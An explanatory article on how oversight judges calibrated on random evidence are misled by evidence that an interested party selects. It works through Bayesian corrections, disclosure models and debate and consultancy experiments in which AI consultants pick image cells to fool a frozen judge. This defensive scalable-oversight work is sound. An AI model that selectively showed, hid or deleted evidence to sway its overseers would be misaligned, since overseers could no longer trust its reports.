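# Judges trained on random evidence and shown selected evidence

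## The problem: a judge calibrated on one kind of evidence and used on another

An oversight judge is a person or an AI model that decides, from a limited sample of evidence, whether an AI system's answer or conduct is right. The judge might be a reviewer who reads a developer's test results before a release, or a small language model that grades the work of a larger one. Such judges carry out scalable oversight, which *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes as the attempt to supervise AI systems that may be more capable than the evaluator. Problems arise when a judge that learned from randomly drawn evidence is shown evidence that somebody selected.

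A judge rarely sees all the evidence. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives two reasons: a question can be too big to show anyone (examples include a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky and the whole internet), and human time is expensive. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) adds that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, can act faster than a person can review their work. So someone has to choose what the judge sees, and better instructions may not make up for a poor choice. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes an experiment that switched parts of a language-model judge's input on and off in every combination. In a post hoc analysis, what the judge detected depended on the evidence, and what it reported depended on the instructions.

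### Random evidence and selected evidence

The *evidence pool* is all the items that someone could have shown the judge, such as every test a developer ran or every page of a long document. *Random evidence* comes from the pool by chance. *Selected evidence*, also called "filtered evidence", consists of true items that someone chose because of their content. According to the LessWrong entry *Filtered evidence*, it may mislead badly but can still be useful to a careful reader.

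The *interested party* is whoever chooses the evidence and gains from a particular verdict. The *selection rule* is the chance that an item reaches the judge, as a function of the item's content. A developer who shows every pass and hides every failure has a selection rule of 1 for passes and 0 for failures. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) gives the familiar examples of litigants who choose their exhibits and political organisations that circulate favourable studies. In both cases, the record as a whole can mislead even if every item in it is true.

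Training on random evidence is the easy default. A builder takes cases with known answers, hides most of each case at random, and trains the judge to predict the answer from what remains. Each labelled case yields many training examples, and nobody has to build or imagine an adversary. Irving and colleagues trained an image judge on randomly chosen pixels, then held it fixed while competing agents chose the pixels. They held it fixed because training the judge alongside the agents would assume that someone knows the truth during the game, and their method is supposed to work without that knowledge.

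A *frozen judge* trains once, on random evidence, and does not update while others select evidence against it. In *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a 2026 reworking of the pixel experiment, the frozen judges were close to the best possible on random evidence but reliably exploitable on selected evidence.

### Five passed checks

A judge is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of the systems it rates 88% likely to be safe, about 88% should turn out safe. Calibration is always relative to a source of cases, so a judge can be calibrated for one source but not for another.

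To see how a judge gets to a figure like 88%, suppose an AI system is either safe or unsafe, with even odds. A safe system passes any given check with chance 0.9, an unsafe one with chance 0.6, and the checks are independent of one another. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. For a single pass it is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. *Bayes' rule* then gives the new odds:

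odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The developer may show the judge at most five results, and shows five passes. Five independent passes have a likelihood ratio of 1.5⁵, or 7.59. The prior odds were 1 to 1, so the odds become 7.59 to 1 in favour of safety, which is a probability of 7.59 / 8.59, or 88%.

That answer is right if the developer ran exactly five checks, or drew five at random from a larger set. A *naive judge*, which treats selected evidence as if it were random, gives the same answer however the developer chose the five.

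Now suppose the developer ran six checks and showed the best five. The judge needs the chance that *this display* would appear, and that has two parts: the chance of the results occurring and the chance of the developer showing them once they have occurred. With a selection rule included, the likelihood ratio becomes

(chance of occurring if safe × chance of being shown if safe) / (chance of occurring if unsafe × chance of being shown if unsafe)

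added up, above and below the line, over every set of results that could have led to the same display. Here the developer can show five passes whenever at least five of the six checks passed, so there are two routes to count.

- If the system is safe, exactly five passes have chance 6 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1 = 0.354, and six passes have chance 0.9⁶ = 0.531. The total is 0.886.
- If it is unsafe, exactly five passes have chance 6 × 0.6⁵ × 0.4 = 0.187, and six passes have chance 0.6⁶ = 0.047. The total is 0.233.

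The likelihood ratio is 0.886 / 0.233 = 3.80, and the probability of safety is 3.80 / 4.80, or 79%. One hidden check halves the likelihood ratio. The method is the same for larger pools, but the sum has more terms.

| Checks in the pool | Chance of showing five passes if safe | Chance of showing five passes if unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Probability of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.078 | 7.59 | 88% |
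| 6 | 0.886 | 0.233 | 3.80 | 79% |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.834 | 1.20 | 55% |
| 20 | almost 1 | 0.9997 | 1.00 | 50% |

The naive judge is 88% sure in every row, even though more unsafe systems can produce the same perfect display as the pool grows. With ten checks in the pool, 83% of unsafe systems can produce it. With twenty, practically all of them can, so the judge learns almost nothing from it.

When a developer shows only passes, the content of each shown result carries no information about whether the system is safe. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) gives the general formula, in which the ordinary likelihood is scaled up for data points that the selection favours, then divided by the chance, under the same hypothesis, that anything is selected. Here, the chance that a shown result is a pass is 0.9 / 0.9 if the system is safe and 0.6 / 0.6 if it is unsafe, and both equal 1. The judge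 can learn only from the fact that the developer found five passes to show, which is modest evidence of safety if the developer ran six checks and almost none if it ran twenty.

A judge needs to adjust for selection when the choice of evidence depended on results the judge cannot see. *Coping with Selection Effects* (2019), a primer on regression with truncated data, accordingly says that selection can be ignored only if it does not depend on unobserved data. According to *Bayesian Selective Inference*, the predominant Bayesian view until recent years was that selection calls for no adjustment. The reasoning is that Bayes' rule already conditions on the data, so the reason for looking at those data doesn't matter. This is correct when the data in hand determine whether the selection would have happened. For example, a judge who can see all ten results can ignore which five the developer highlighted.

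Selection can reverse the conclusion that evidence supports, as well as weaken it. The essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* imagines a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with even odds between the two. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. A follow-up, *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, works out two cases. If the reporter would have reported those three flips whatever they showed, each head doubles the odds, and the probability that the coin favours heads is 0.89. If the reporter mentions every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, so the odds that the coin favours heads are 1 to 16, and the probability is 0.06. A judge who knows the reporting rule can get the right probability in either case, but a judge who assumes the wrong rule can get a badly wrong one.

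People are rarely as naive as the naive judge. *Selection neglect* is the broader failing of making too little allowance, or none, for how the evidence was chosen. Cao and Sun model a receiver who averages the disclosed observations without any correction, but they read the experimental literature as evidence that people are not sceptical enough, rather than not sceptical at all. In the ten-check case, a half-sceptical judge whose confidence fell from 88% to 75% would still be far too confident.

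### Different inputs, and a different meaning for the same input

Whether more training data will help a model handle unfamiliar data, as engineers usually expect, depends on what has changed. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) sets out the standard distinction. Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the correct label for any given input stays the same. *Concept shift* is a change in how the same inputs should be labeled. For example, a newspaper in another place might sort the same articles differently into local and world news.

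Each definition holds the other factor fixed, but selection changes both, as the safety checks show. Suppose the judge trained on five random results from each system. It saw five passes for 59% of the safe systems and 8% of the unsafe ones, or about a third of all cases. If the developer then starts to pick the best five of ten results, the inputs change, and the judge sees five passes in 92% of cases. The share of five-pass displays that come from safe systems also drops from 88% to 55%, so five passes are now weaker evidence that a system is safe.

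More random data can help only with the change in inputs. If the builder notices that perfect displays have become common and collects thousands more of them by random sampling, the new data will again show that 88% of such systems are safe. The judge will learn that figure more precisely, but the figure no longer applies to the selected displays it now sees. A test on fresh random samples won't reveal the problem either, because the judge is calibrated on random samples.

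This problem is familiar in epidemiology. In *Overcoming Selection Bias in Statistical Studies With Amortized Bayesian Inference*, Arruda, Chervet and colleagues (2026) give the example of a survey of past infection in which women are more likely to have been infected but less likely to take part, so the estimate is too low. A larger survey with the same pattern of participation would reduce the random error but not the bias. The paper adds that when an analysis leaves out the selection mechanism, standard calibration checks cannot reveal the resulting bias. Its remedy is to build selection into the simulated data used to train the method, so that the method is calibrated on the kind of evidence it will be used on.

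### Where selected evidence comes from

In AI oversight, the clearest source of selected evidence is *consultancy*, a protocol in which one party proposes an answer and chooses the evidence for it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) studies a version in which a single AI tries to convince a judge who may ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and notes that when people judge human consultants, many of their errors arise because the consultant obscures the relevant evidence.

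*Debate* is a protocol in which two opposed parties take turns choosing evidence or arguments. Irving and colleagues proposed it in the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that each side has a motive to bring in whatever the other leaves out. The judge still sees selected evidence, but it is selected by two parties who want different verdicts. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that, in a test on Covid-19 claims, consultancy tended to raise people's confidence whether or not they were right, while debate brought confidence closer to accuracy.

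*Publication bias* is one version of this problem in science. It occurs when researchers or journals report or withhold results depending on what they found. A study often reports a *p-value*, the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect, and by convention a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. If only significant findings are published, a reader of the journals is in the position of the judge with five passes. The distortion can be large. Gelman (2023), in *A chain as strong as its strongest link?*, cites work showing that published effect sizes are often too big by a factor of two or more.

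*P-hacking* happens earlier, inside a single study, when a researcher tries several analyses and reports one because its result is favourable. A p-value is calibrated for an analysis chosen without regard to its result. Someone who runs twenty independent analyses where no effect exists has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one p-value below 0.05, and if they report only that one, it looks the same as a result from an analysis chosen in advance. Researchers can also prefer nonsignificant results. Chuard, Vrtílek and colleagues, in *Evidence that nonsignificant results are sometimes preferred*, introduced the term "reverse p-hacking" for practices that aim at such results. AI developers may well feel the same temptation, since they often hope a safety test will find nothing.

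A scientific literature is a useful model for the judge's problem because the studies in it are also selected partly for their results. The selection criteria differ between fields. *Of Forking Paths and Tied Hands*, a review written for economists, lists significance, agreement with theory, surprisingness and plausibility, and describes how selection biases estimates and distorts beliefs. Researchers have long worked on the problem, and some of their tools do what the judge needs, such as the *selection model*, a statistical model that estimates the effect and the selection rule together. The comparison is imperfect because these tools mostly draw on dozens of studies by different teams, each with a stated margin of error, whereas a judge may have five results from one developer and not know how many others exist.

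## Working out what selected evidence supports

Bayes' rule gives the right answer for selected evidence if the likelihood ratio accounts for the rule the selector used to choose it. To work out that rule, a judge needs to know how many items are in the pool, how many the selector may show, which verdict the selector wants, and what the selector knew when choosing.

The limit on how many results the selector may show can matter as much as the size of the pool. In the safety-check example, the developer ran ten checks and showed five passes. If the developer could show only five results, the probability of safety is 55%. If the developer could have shown every pass, the other five results must be failures, and the probability is below 1%.

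The selector's aim also affects what the evidence supports. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a third possible rule for the reporter who says that the fourth, sixth and ninth coin flips came up heads. Under this rule, the reporter mentions those flips only if the probability that the coin favours heads is above 98%. If the reporter calculates that probability from all ten flips, at least eight must be heads. The same report then supports odds of about 101 to 1 that the coin favours heads, compared with 8 to 1 and 1 to 16 under the two rules described earlier.

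Yudkowsky uses the Monty Hall problem to show why the selector's knowledge matters. Money is behind one of three doors. A contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 2, which has nothing behind it. If the host knows where the money is and always opens an unpicked door with nothing behind it, the money is behind door 3 with probability 2/3. If the host opens door 2 whatever is behind it, the money is equally likely to be behind door 1 or door 3.

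Evidence often arrives one piece at a time, and when the selector stops is then informative. Yudkowsky argues in the comments under the essay that confidence should rise slowly while a one-sided arguer keeps finding points to make, then drop sharply when the arguer finishes. Suppose the reporter in the coin example announces every head in the ten flips, without saying which flips they were. After the third head, the probability that the coin favours heads has risen from 0.50 to 0.59. If the reporter then stops, the probability falls to 0.06, as in the earlier example.

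Selection alone still doesn't justify throwing out evidence. Yudkowsky warns against using it as an all-purpose excuse for ignoring unwelcome arguments. The selected items are still true, and a judge who already knows the other side's best evidence has no reason to suppose there is more.

### Unravelling

If a judge assumes the worst about anything missing, a selector who expects this has no reason to leave anything out. Economists call the result *unravelling*. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains it with a box of apples. The buyer knows that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may keep quiet or say something vague, such as "at least three", but can't lie.

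Suppose the buyer takes silence to mean an average box of 50 apples. Every seller with more than 50 then does better to state the number. Once they do, the silent sellers' boxes hold between 0 and 50 apples, or 25 on average, so sellers with more than 25 state their numbers too. This continues until a silent seller must have an empty box. The same reasoning applies to vague claims. "At least six" comes to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have earned more by saying "at least seven".

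Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the result for a salesman who has any number of pieces of data about a product and earns more when the buyer thinks better of it. The proof is short:

1. The salesman can always show everything, so in equilibrium the buyer's estimate is never lower than full disclosure would have made it.
2. A buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average, so over all possible cases the estimates have the same average as they would under full disclosure.
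3. If no estimate is lower and the averages are equal, no estimate can be higher either. The buyer ends up with the same estimate as if the salesman had shown everything.

If a developer is known to have ten results and to be free to show all of them, a judge should count each missing result as a failure.

Unravelling requires demanding conditions, however. Grossman considers only truthful claims that anyone can verify for free after the sale. The buyer also has to know that the seller has the information and which decision the seller wants. Milgrom points out that the buyer must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Finally, the seller has to expect a sceptical buyer. A naive judge puts no pressure on anyone to disclose, so unravelling never starts.

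### When the judge doesn't know how much evidence exists

Milgrom suggests treating the number of items as a random quantity that the buyer can't verify, but doesn't explore that case. Gao (2023), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, summarises a simple version that Dye published in 1985. The sender has one piece of evidence with probability p, and otherwise has none. A silent sender may now simply have no evidence, so a sender with bad evidence can conceal it by staying silent too.

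To see how much they can hide, suppose that quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the evidence, if it exists, reveals it exactly. The sender shows any quality above some threshold t and hides the rest. At the threshold the sender must be indifferent, so t has to equal the receiver's estimate after silence. Silence comes from senders with no evidence (chance 1 − p, average quality 0.5) and from senders who are hiding something (chance p × t, average quality t/2). Setting the overall average equal to t gives

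t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

If the evidence exists with probability 0.5, the sender hides any quality below 0.41. At a probability of 0.9 the threshold is 0.24, and at 0.99 it is 0.09, so a receiver who is 99% sure that the evidence exists will still never see the worst 9% of results.

In Dye's model, then, senders become less selective as the evidence becomes more likely to exist. However, *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) finds that disclosure becomes more selective as communication succeeds more often, at least in equilibria with a constant threshold.

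Gao studies the opposite extreme from a single item. The sender has a very large dataset and can delete any part of it, and the receiver doesn't know how much data there was originally. One of Gao's examples is an algorithm for predicting rain, which may be good or poor. Both versions do equally well on wet days, but the poor one often predicts rain on days that stay dry. The table shows how the owner of a poor algorithm can make it look like a good one.

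| Outcome | Good algorithm, 100 records | Poor algorithm, 150 records | What the poor algorithm's owner shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted dry, stayed dry | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Predicted rain, rained | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Predicted rain, stayed dry | 10 | 45 | 10 |
| Predicted dry, rained | 10 | 15 | 10 |

After 50 deletions, the display is identical to the complete record of a good algorithm. The owner needs 1.5 times as much data to produce this match, because the most telling outcome (a correct prediction of dry weather) is 1.5 times as common for a good algorithm as for a poor one. In Gao's model, this ratio, the largest between the two distributions, is all that matters about them. A judge could therefore distinguish good algorithms from poor ones just as well using only the count of the most telling outcome.

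The only clue left is the size of the display. Gao works out what it is worth when good and poor algorithms are equally likely and the receiver thinks that a dataset about half the maximum size is most likely. If the display has exactly the composition of a good algorithm's record, the probability that the algorithm is good is:

- 31% if the display is less than a third of the maximum size
- 57% if it is half the maximum
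- 73% if it is 60% of the maximum
- 100% if it is two-thirds of the maximum or more, since a poor algorithm's owner could never have enough data to produce it.

Deletion makes datasets smaller, so showing a small dataset counts against the algorithm even when the data's composition is perfect. This penalizes honest senders who have little data. Gao also concludes that nobody can detect this kind of deletion from the composition of the data alone, so a judge needs some prior belief about how much data the sender should have. As uncertainty about that amount shrinks, the outcome approaches full disclosure.

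In both models the pool already exists when the sender chooses from it. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) lets the sender add to it. The sender commits to one public experiment, then may run more in private and publish only some of the results. One of the paper's examples is drug companies, which pre-register some trials but can run others after approval. If the receiver knows that the sender can run at most t extra experiments, the sender can run t uninformative ones and publish them all, which proves that nothing is hidden. If the receiver doesn't know t, a sender who can run only a few extra experiments cannot give this proof.

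Dai and colleagues illustrate the temptation to publish selectively with a sender who wants a receiver to take the highest action possible. The receiver takes action 0 if the probability of a good state is below 1/3, action 2 if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and action 3 if it is above 2/3. Suppose the public experiment leaves the probability at 1/2. The sender can then run a private test that reveals the state, and publish the result only if the state is good. If the receiver doesn't suspect a private test, the action rises to 3 in the good state and stays at 2 in the bad one.

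A suspicious receiver must treat silence as bad news. If the sender was able to run such a test with probability q, and would have published good news, silence lowers the probability of the good state from 1/2 to (1 − q)/(2 − q). Once q passes 1/2, this probability falls below 1/3 and the receiver takes action 0, even if the sender had no means of running a second test. If the public experiment had left the probability at 3/4, the receiver would already take the highest action, and the sender would have nothing to gain from hidden tests. So a judge should worry most about hidden follow-up work when the first result leaves the probability close to a threshold that the interested party wants to cross.

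### When there is room only for the best items

Unravelling can also fail when the judge knows the size of the pool but can't take in all of it. Milgrom considers a buyer who can absorb only some of the salesman's observations, which are independent given the product's quality, with higher observations always indicating higher quality. In equilibrium, the salesman reports as many of the most favourable observations as the buyer can absorb. The buyer assumes that each missing observation is no better than the worst one reported, which is much milder than assuming that each is the worst possible.

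In the simplest case, a selector shows the judge only the highest of k items, each equal to the true value plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest item is then the true value plus the highest of k noise draws. A judge who knows k can subtract the expected value of that highest draw to get an estimate that is right on average.

The table gives this correction and the standard deviation that remains after it. The last two columns repeat the calculation for exponential noise, which has the same standard deviation but produces very high values more often. Both corrections are relative to an average item.

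| Pool size k | Correction, normal | Standard deviation, normal | Correction, exponential | Standard deviation, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.67 | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.59 | 1.93 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.43 | 4.19 | 1.28 |

With normal noise, an informed judge learns more from the best of k items than from a random item. The upper tail of a normal distribution thins out so fast that the highest of 100 noise draws nearly always lands in a narrow band, whose location the judge knows. After the judge corrects for this, the best of ten items is about as precise as the average of three random items, and the best of 100 is about as precise as the average of five. The average of all 100 items would be far more precise, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

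A naive judge gets none of this benefit. If it puts an ordinary 95% interval around the best of ten, the interval misses the true value 22% of the time, and this rises to 92% with the best of 100.

With exponential noise, selecting the highest item makes the evidence worse even for an informed judge. The gap between the highest and second-highest draws varies as much as a single fresh draw, however large the pool is, so the highest item's score stays widely spread. An AI agent whose runs are mostly ordinary but occasionally spectacular might produce scores like this, and its best run would be a poor guide to the rest. Selecting the lowest item has the opposite effect, since the lowest of ten exponential items has a standard deviation of only 0.1.

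Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) give the general result in *Strategic Sample Selection*. They compare the highest items from a larger sample with the same number of random items, for an evaluator who, as Cao and Sun note, anticipates the selection. Whether selection helps the evaluator depends on the *reverse hazard rate*, which is the probability density at an observed value divided by the probability of observing that value or less. Selection always helps if this rate is *log-supermodular*, meaning that the ratio of the rate under a higher true value to the rate under a lower one rises with the observed value. It always harms the evaluator if the rate is *log-submodular*, meaning that this ratio falls. The result covers a broad class of decisions in which, roughly, a higher true value calls for a higher action.

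The condition is easier to check when the true value only shifts the noise up or down, as in the table. Selection then helps if the logarithm of the noise's reverse hazard rate is concave (curves downward), as it is for normal noise, and harms if it is convex (curves upward), as it is for exponential noise. For the Gumbel distribution, which lies between these cases, the logarithm is a straight line. The highest of k Gumbel draws has the same distribution as one draw, moved up by the natural logarithm of k, so a judge who knows k neither gains nor loses.

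The University of Copenhagen's *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker* illustrates the question with an examiner who can either choose questions at random or let the candidate pick favourites from a larger batch. According to its theorem, the better choice depends on how performance varies between questions. This also helps explain why selection did so much damage in the safety-check example. A normally distributed score has no upper limit, so a better system can still show a higher best score, but on a pass/fail check no system can show anything better than a pass.

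### Why the selector is hard to model

These calculations are short because the items have a simple structure. Milgrom's observations run from worse to better, and Gao's records fall into a few types. An agent's logs or a set of documents have no such structure. There are about 75 million ways to choose five items from 100, and the full calculation requires the probability that the selector would show these five, for every pool that might exist. A strategic selector also chooses items based on how the judge is likely to react, so the judge has to work out what reaction the selector expected.

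*Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, an essay by Abram Demski listed in the LessWrong entry *Filtered evidence*, challenges the standard Bayesian advice to condition on the fact that someone made a statement as well as on the statement itself. To do that perfectly, a listener has to know why the speaker made the statement, which in the worst case could require knowing everything the speaker will go on to say. The problem remains even if the listener's hypotheses include an accurate model of the speaker.

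A real judge will therefore assume a simplified selector, such as one who shows the most favourable items that fit. This is a reasonable default for a capable selector with a known aim, but it can be wrong if the selector has seen only part of the pool or holds back the strongest items to avoid suspicion.

### When the pool size is unknown

Often the judge knows what the selector wants but not the size of the pool, k. One remedy is to put a prior on k. Suppose a judge sees one score with normal noise of standard deviation 1, knows that it is the best of k, and thinks that k is equally likely to be 1, 10 or 100. With no other information about the true value, the best estimate is the score minus 1.35, the average of the corrections for the three pool sizes. The standard deviation of that estimate is about 1.26, compared with 1 for a single random item, so uncertainty about the pool size outweighs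 the benefit of selection.

The judge should average the *likelihoods* over the possible pool sizes and only then work out a verdict. In the safety-check example, a pool of 5 gives 88% and a pool of 20 gives 50%. If the two sizes are equally likely beforehand, the right answer is 60%. This is lower than 69%, the average of the two verdicts, because five passes are easier to produce from the larger pool, so seeing them makes the larger pool more probable.

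The prior on k may also need to differ between hypotheses. A developer who keeps running tests until enough of them look good will need more tests for a bad system than for a good one. A large pool is then evidence that the system is bad, and a judge who uses the same prior under both hypotheses will be too confident that the system is good.

If nobody can defend a particular prior, the judge can report the verdict as a function of k. Say a developer shows one score that is 2 standard deviations above the pass mark, again with normal noise. The corrected estimate is 1.44 above the mark if the score was the best of two, 0.84 if it was the best of five, and 0.46 if it was the best of ten. For the best of 100, it is 0.51 below the mark. The estimate falls to the mark at a pool of about 27 runs, so the judge can report that the system probably passes unless the developer made more than that.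 Someone with access to the developer's records can then check the number of runs.

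## Measuring how far a judge is misled: image classifiers trained on random pixels

An experimenter can measure how far selection misleads a judge by training the judge on random evidence, letting a strong selector choose evidence to mislead it, and counting the errors. Small images suit this test because they come with correct labels, the selector can't fake pixels, and a computer can try thousands of selections for each image. Two experiments of this kind, from 2018 and 2026, show that whether selection reduces the judge's accuracy, and by how much, depends on the baseline.

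### The 2018 digit game

Irving and colleagues built their game on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two players see the whole image and each names a digit. They then take turns revealing pixels to the judge, a small neural network, one at a time until it has four or six. Every revealed pixel must be nonzero, meaning it lies on the pen stroke. The judge scores the digits, and the player whose digit scores higher wins.

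The judge was trained to recognise digits from nonzero pixels drawn at random. On new random pixels it was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four, compared with about 10% for blind guessing. It then stayed fixed while the players chose pixels by *Monte Carlo tree search*, which rates a move by playing out many possible continuations. The players ran 10,000 playouts per move and scored the results with the judge itself, so they could predict its output almost exactly.

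One player always argued for the true digit and the other always lied. In the main version, the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start. A separate game was played for each of the nine possible lies, and the image counted as a win for the liar if any of the lies succeeded. In another version, which was harder for the honest player, the liar made no commitment and won whenever the judge's top choice was wrong.

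| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest player wins, liar not committed | Honest player wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The figures average over who moved first, but the order mattered a good deal. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest player won 68.4% of games when moving second but only 51.0% when moving first, barely better than the result with random pixels.

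Commitment helps because the honest player can choose pixels that rule out one particular lie. A liar who hasn't committed can start by arguing for an 8 and then switch to a 3. Commitment also makes the task easier, because the judge only has to compare two digits instead of ten. The increase from 59.4% to 88.9% therefore reflects both better evidence and an easier task. The increase from 59.4% to 74.4% is the fairer comparison, because the judge chooses among all ten digits in both cases.

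On random pixels the judge's mistakes were spread fairly widely over the digits, but in debates with commitment the winning lies were mostly 8s and 9s. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that this happened because players may reveal only nonzero pixels, so an honest player can't refute an 8 by revealing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. A judge could be misled in the same way by an agent's log that records actions but not omissions. Anyone testing a judge should therefore look at which false claims it accepts as well as how many.

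The 2018 experiment has no condition in which one party selects all the evidence. It shows that evidence chosen by two opponents can be better than random evidence, but not how one interested party could influence the same judge. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on later work, an experiment with human debaters introduced consultancy, in which a single party argues to the judge, as the baseline.

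### Thirty-six cells, four of them shown

The 2026 image study adds the lone selector. It divides each image into a grid of 36 cells and shows the judge four of them, blanking out the rest. There are 58,905 ways to choose four cells from 36, and each choice is a *mask*. The researchers trained the judge on random masks and then froze it. For each of 10,000 test images, they computed its verdict on every mask, so the selectors could search exhaustively.

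The images come from three datasets with ten classes each: MNIST, FashionMNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). Each dataset also has a *whitened* version, in which every class has the same average image and the same correlations between pixels. A classifier that only adds up weighted pixel values then does no better than chance, so the judge has to rely on more complicated patterns.

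In consultancy, one agent looks for the class and mask that together get the highest score from the judge, then names that class and shows that mask. In debate, the first agent names a class and an opponent tries to lower the judge's score for it. They take turns picking cells, and in a shorter version each picks two. Neither agent gets a reward for being right.

The study measures two things:

- *Selection accuracy* is how often the class that the agent names is correct.
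- *Judge accuracy* is how often the judge's own top class is correct, given the cells it sees.

The researchers treat selection accuracy as the main measure because people would act on the agent's answer in real use. The frozen judge never receives the class the agent named.

The table compares the two protocols at full strength with three baselines. The *ensemble* is the frozen judge's average verdict over all 58,905 masks of an image. The helpful selector picks the mask that makes the judge most confident in the answer of a second classifier, which is given the whole image. The debate column gives selection accuracy for the version with alternating cells.

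| Dataset | One random mask | Ensemble | Consultancy | Debate | Helpful selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.59% | 93.53% | 90.44% | 95.30% | 99.24% |
| MNIST, whitened | 57.99% | 94.73% | 71.95% | 93.32% | 99.74% |
| FashionMNIST | 66.66% | 79.41% | 72.59% | 79.61% | 90.52% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 55.61% | 72.50% | 50.62% | 73.56% | 96.83% |
| CIFAR10 | 39.30% | 49.09% | 40.86% | 47.83% | 70.15% |
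| CIFAR10, whitened | 31.04% | 44.35% | 31.53% | 40.33% | 67.36% |

### Three baselines, three answers

Consultancy lowers the judge's accuracy on all six datasets compared with the ensemble, by amounts ranging from 3.1 points on MNIST to 22.8 points on whitened MNIST. Compared with one random mask, it lowers accuracy only on whitened FashionMNIST, from 55.61% to 50.62%, and raises it by 30 points on MNIST.

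As the consultant gets better at choosing evidence, its own answer becomes less reliable and the judge's reading of the evidence becomes more reliable. A consultant with no ability to choose evidence names the class that does best on average over all masks, which is the ensemble's answer, and then shows the judge a random mask. On MNIST, its selection accuracy is 93.53%, while the judge's accuracy is 60.59%. A full-strength consultant names the class with the single highest-scoring mask and shows that mask. The judge's top class is then always the class the consultant named, so both accuracies are 90.44%.

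The appropriate baseline depends on what the overseer would do without the consultant. On these images, an overseer with time for only one small sample would usually do better with the consultant's choice than with a random one. If the overseer can run the judge many times, they should average over random samples instead. The consultant has to score every mask to find the best one, and averaging those scores gives a better answer than the chosen mask does on all six datasets.

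Far fewer than 58,905 masks are also enough for the average. In a side experiment with slightly different judges, averaging over 144 random masks gave 45.75% on CIFAR10, compared with 46.12% for all of them.

The helpful selector isolates the effect of the selector's aim, because it shows the judge four cells, as the consultant does. On whitened FashionMNIST, the judge picks the right class 96.83% of the time with the helpful selector and 50.62% of the time with the consultant. For nearly every image, then, there were four cells that would lead the judge to the right class. Part of the 46-point difference comes from the helpful selector's access to a good answer. The consultant could also have worked out that answer from the full image, but had no incentive to use it.

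### Turning selection pressure up and down

A full-strength selector is the worst case, but real selectors vary in skill and effort, so the 2026 study used *quantilizers* to set how hard the agent searches. A quantilizer ranks its options by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. Jessica Taylor at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) came up with the idea, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced it as a safer alternative to agents that maximise. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the example of a 0.1-quantilizer, which takes a random action from the best-scoring 10% of a set of human demonstrations.

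If q is 1, the quantilizer picks at random from all the options. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer. In between, it can't choose any option more than 1/q times as often as random choice would. Suppose one mask in 1,000 badly misleads the judge. A selector limited to the top 10% of masks shows a misleading one at most 1% of the time. At the top 1%, the limit rises to 10%. A selector limited to the top 0.1% might show only misleading masks.

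The study's quantilized consultant ranks all the masks for each class by the judge's confidence in that class. It names the class with the highest average confidence over its top masks, then shows one of those masks at random. On all six datasets, selection accuracy falls almost steadily as the consultant gets stronger, and it never rises more than 0.17 points above its starting value.

On five of the six datasets, judge accuracy instead rises and then falls, peaking between 78% and 95% of the way along the study's scale from random choice to full strength.

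| Dataset | Judge accuracy, no selection | Judge accuracy at its peak | Judge accuracy, full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.59% | 90.44% | 90.44% |
| MNIST, whitened | 57.99% | 79.46% | 71.95% |
| FashionMNIST | 66.66% | 76.71% | 72.59% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 55.61% | 63.17% | 50.62% |
| CIFAR10 | 39.30% | 44.35% | 40.86% |
| CIFAR10, whitened | 31.04% | 35.93% | 31.53% |

The rise happens because, among ordinary masks, those that make the judge confident usually show an informative part of the image. Mild selection therefore mostly removes uninformative views. At full strength, however, the consultant picks the highest of 589,050 scores (ten classes times 58,905 masks). It picks a wrong class if even one unusual mask gives that class a higher score than any mask gives the right class.

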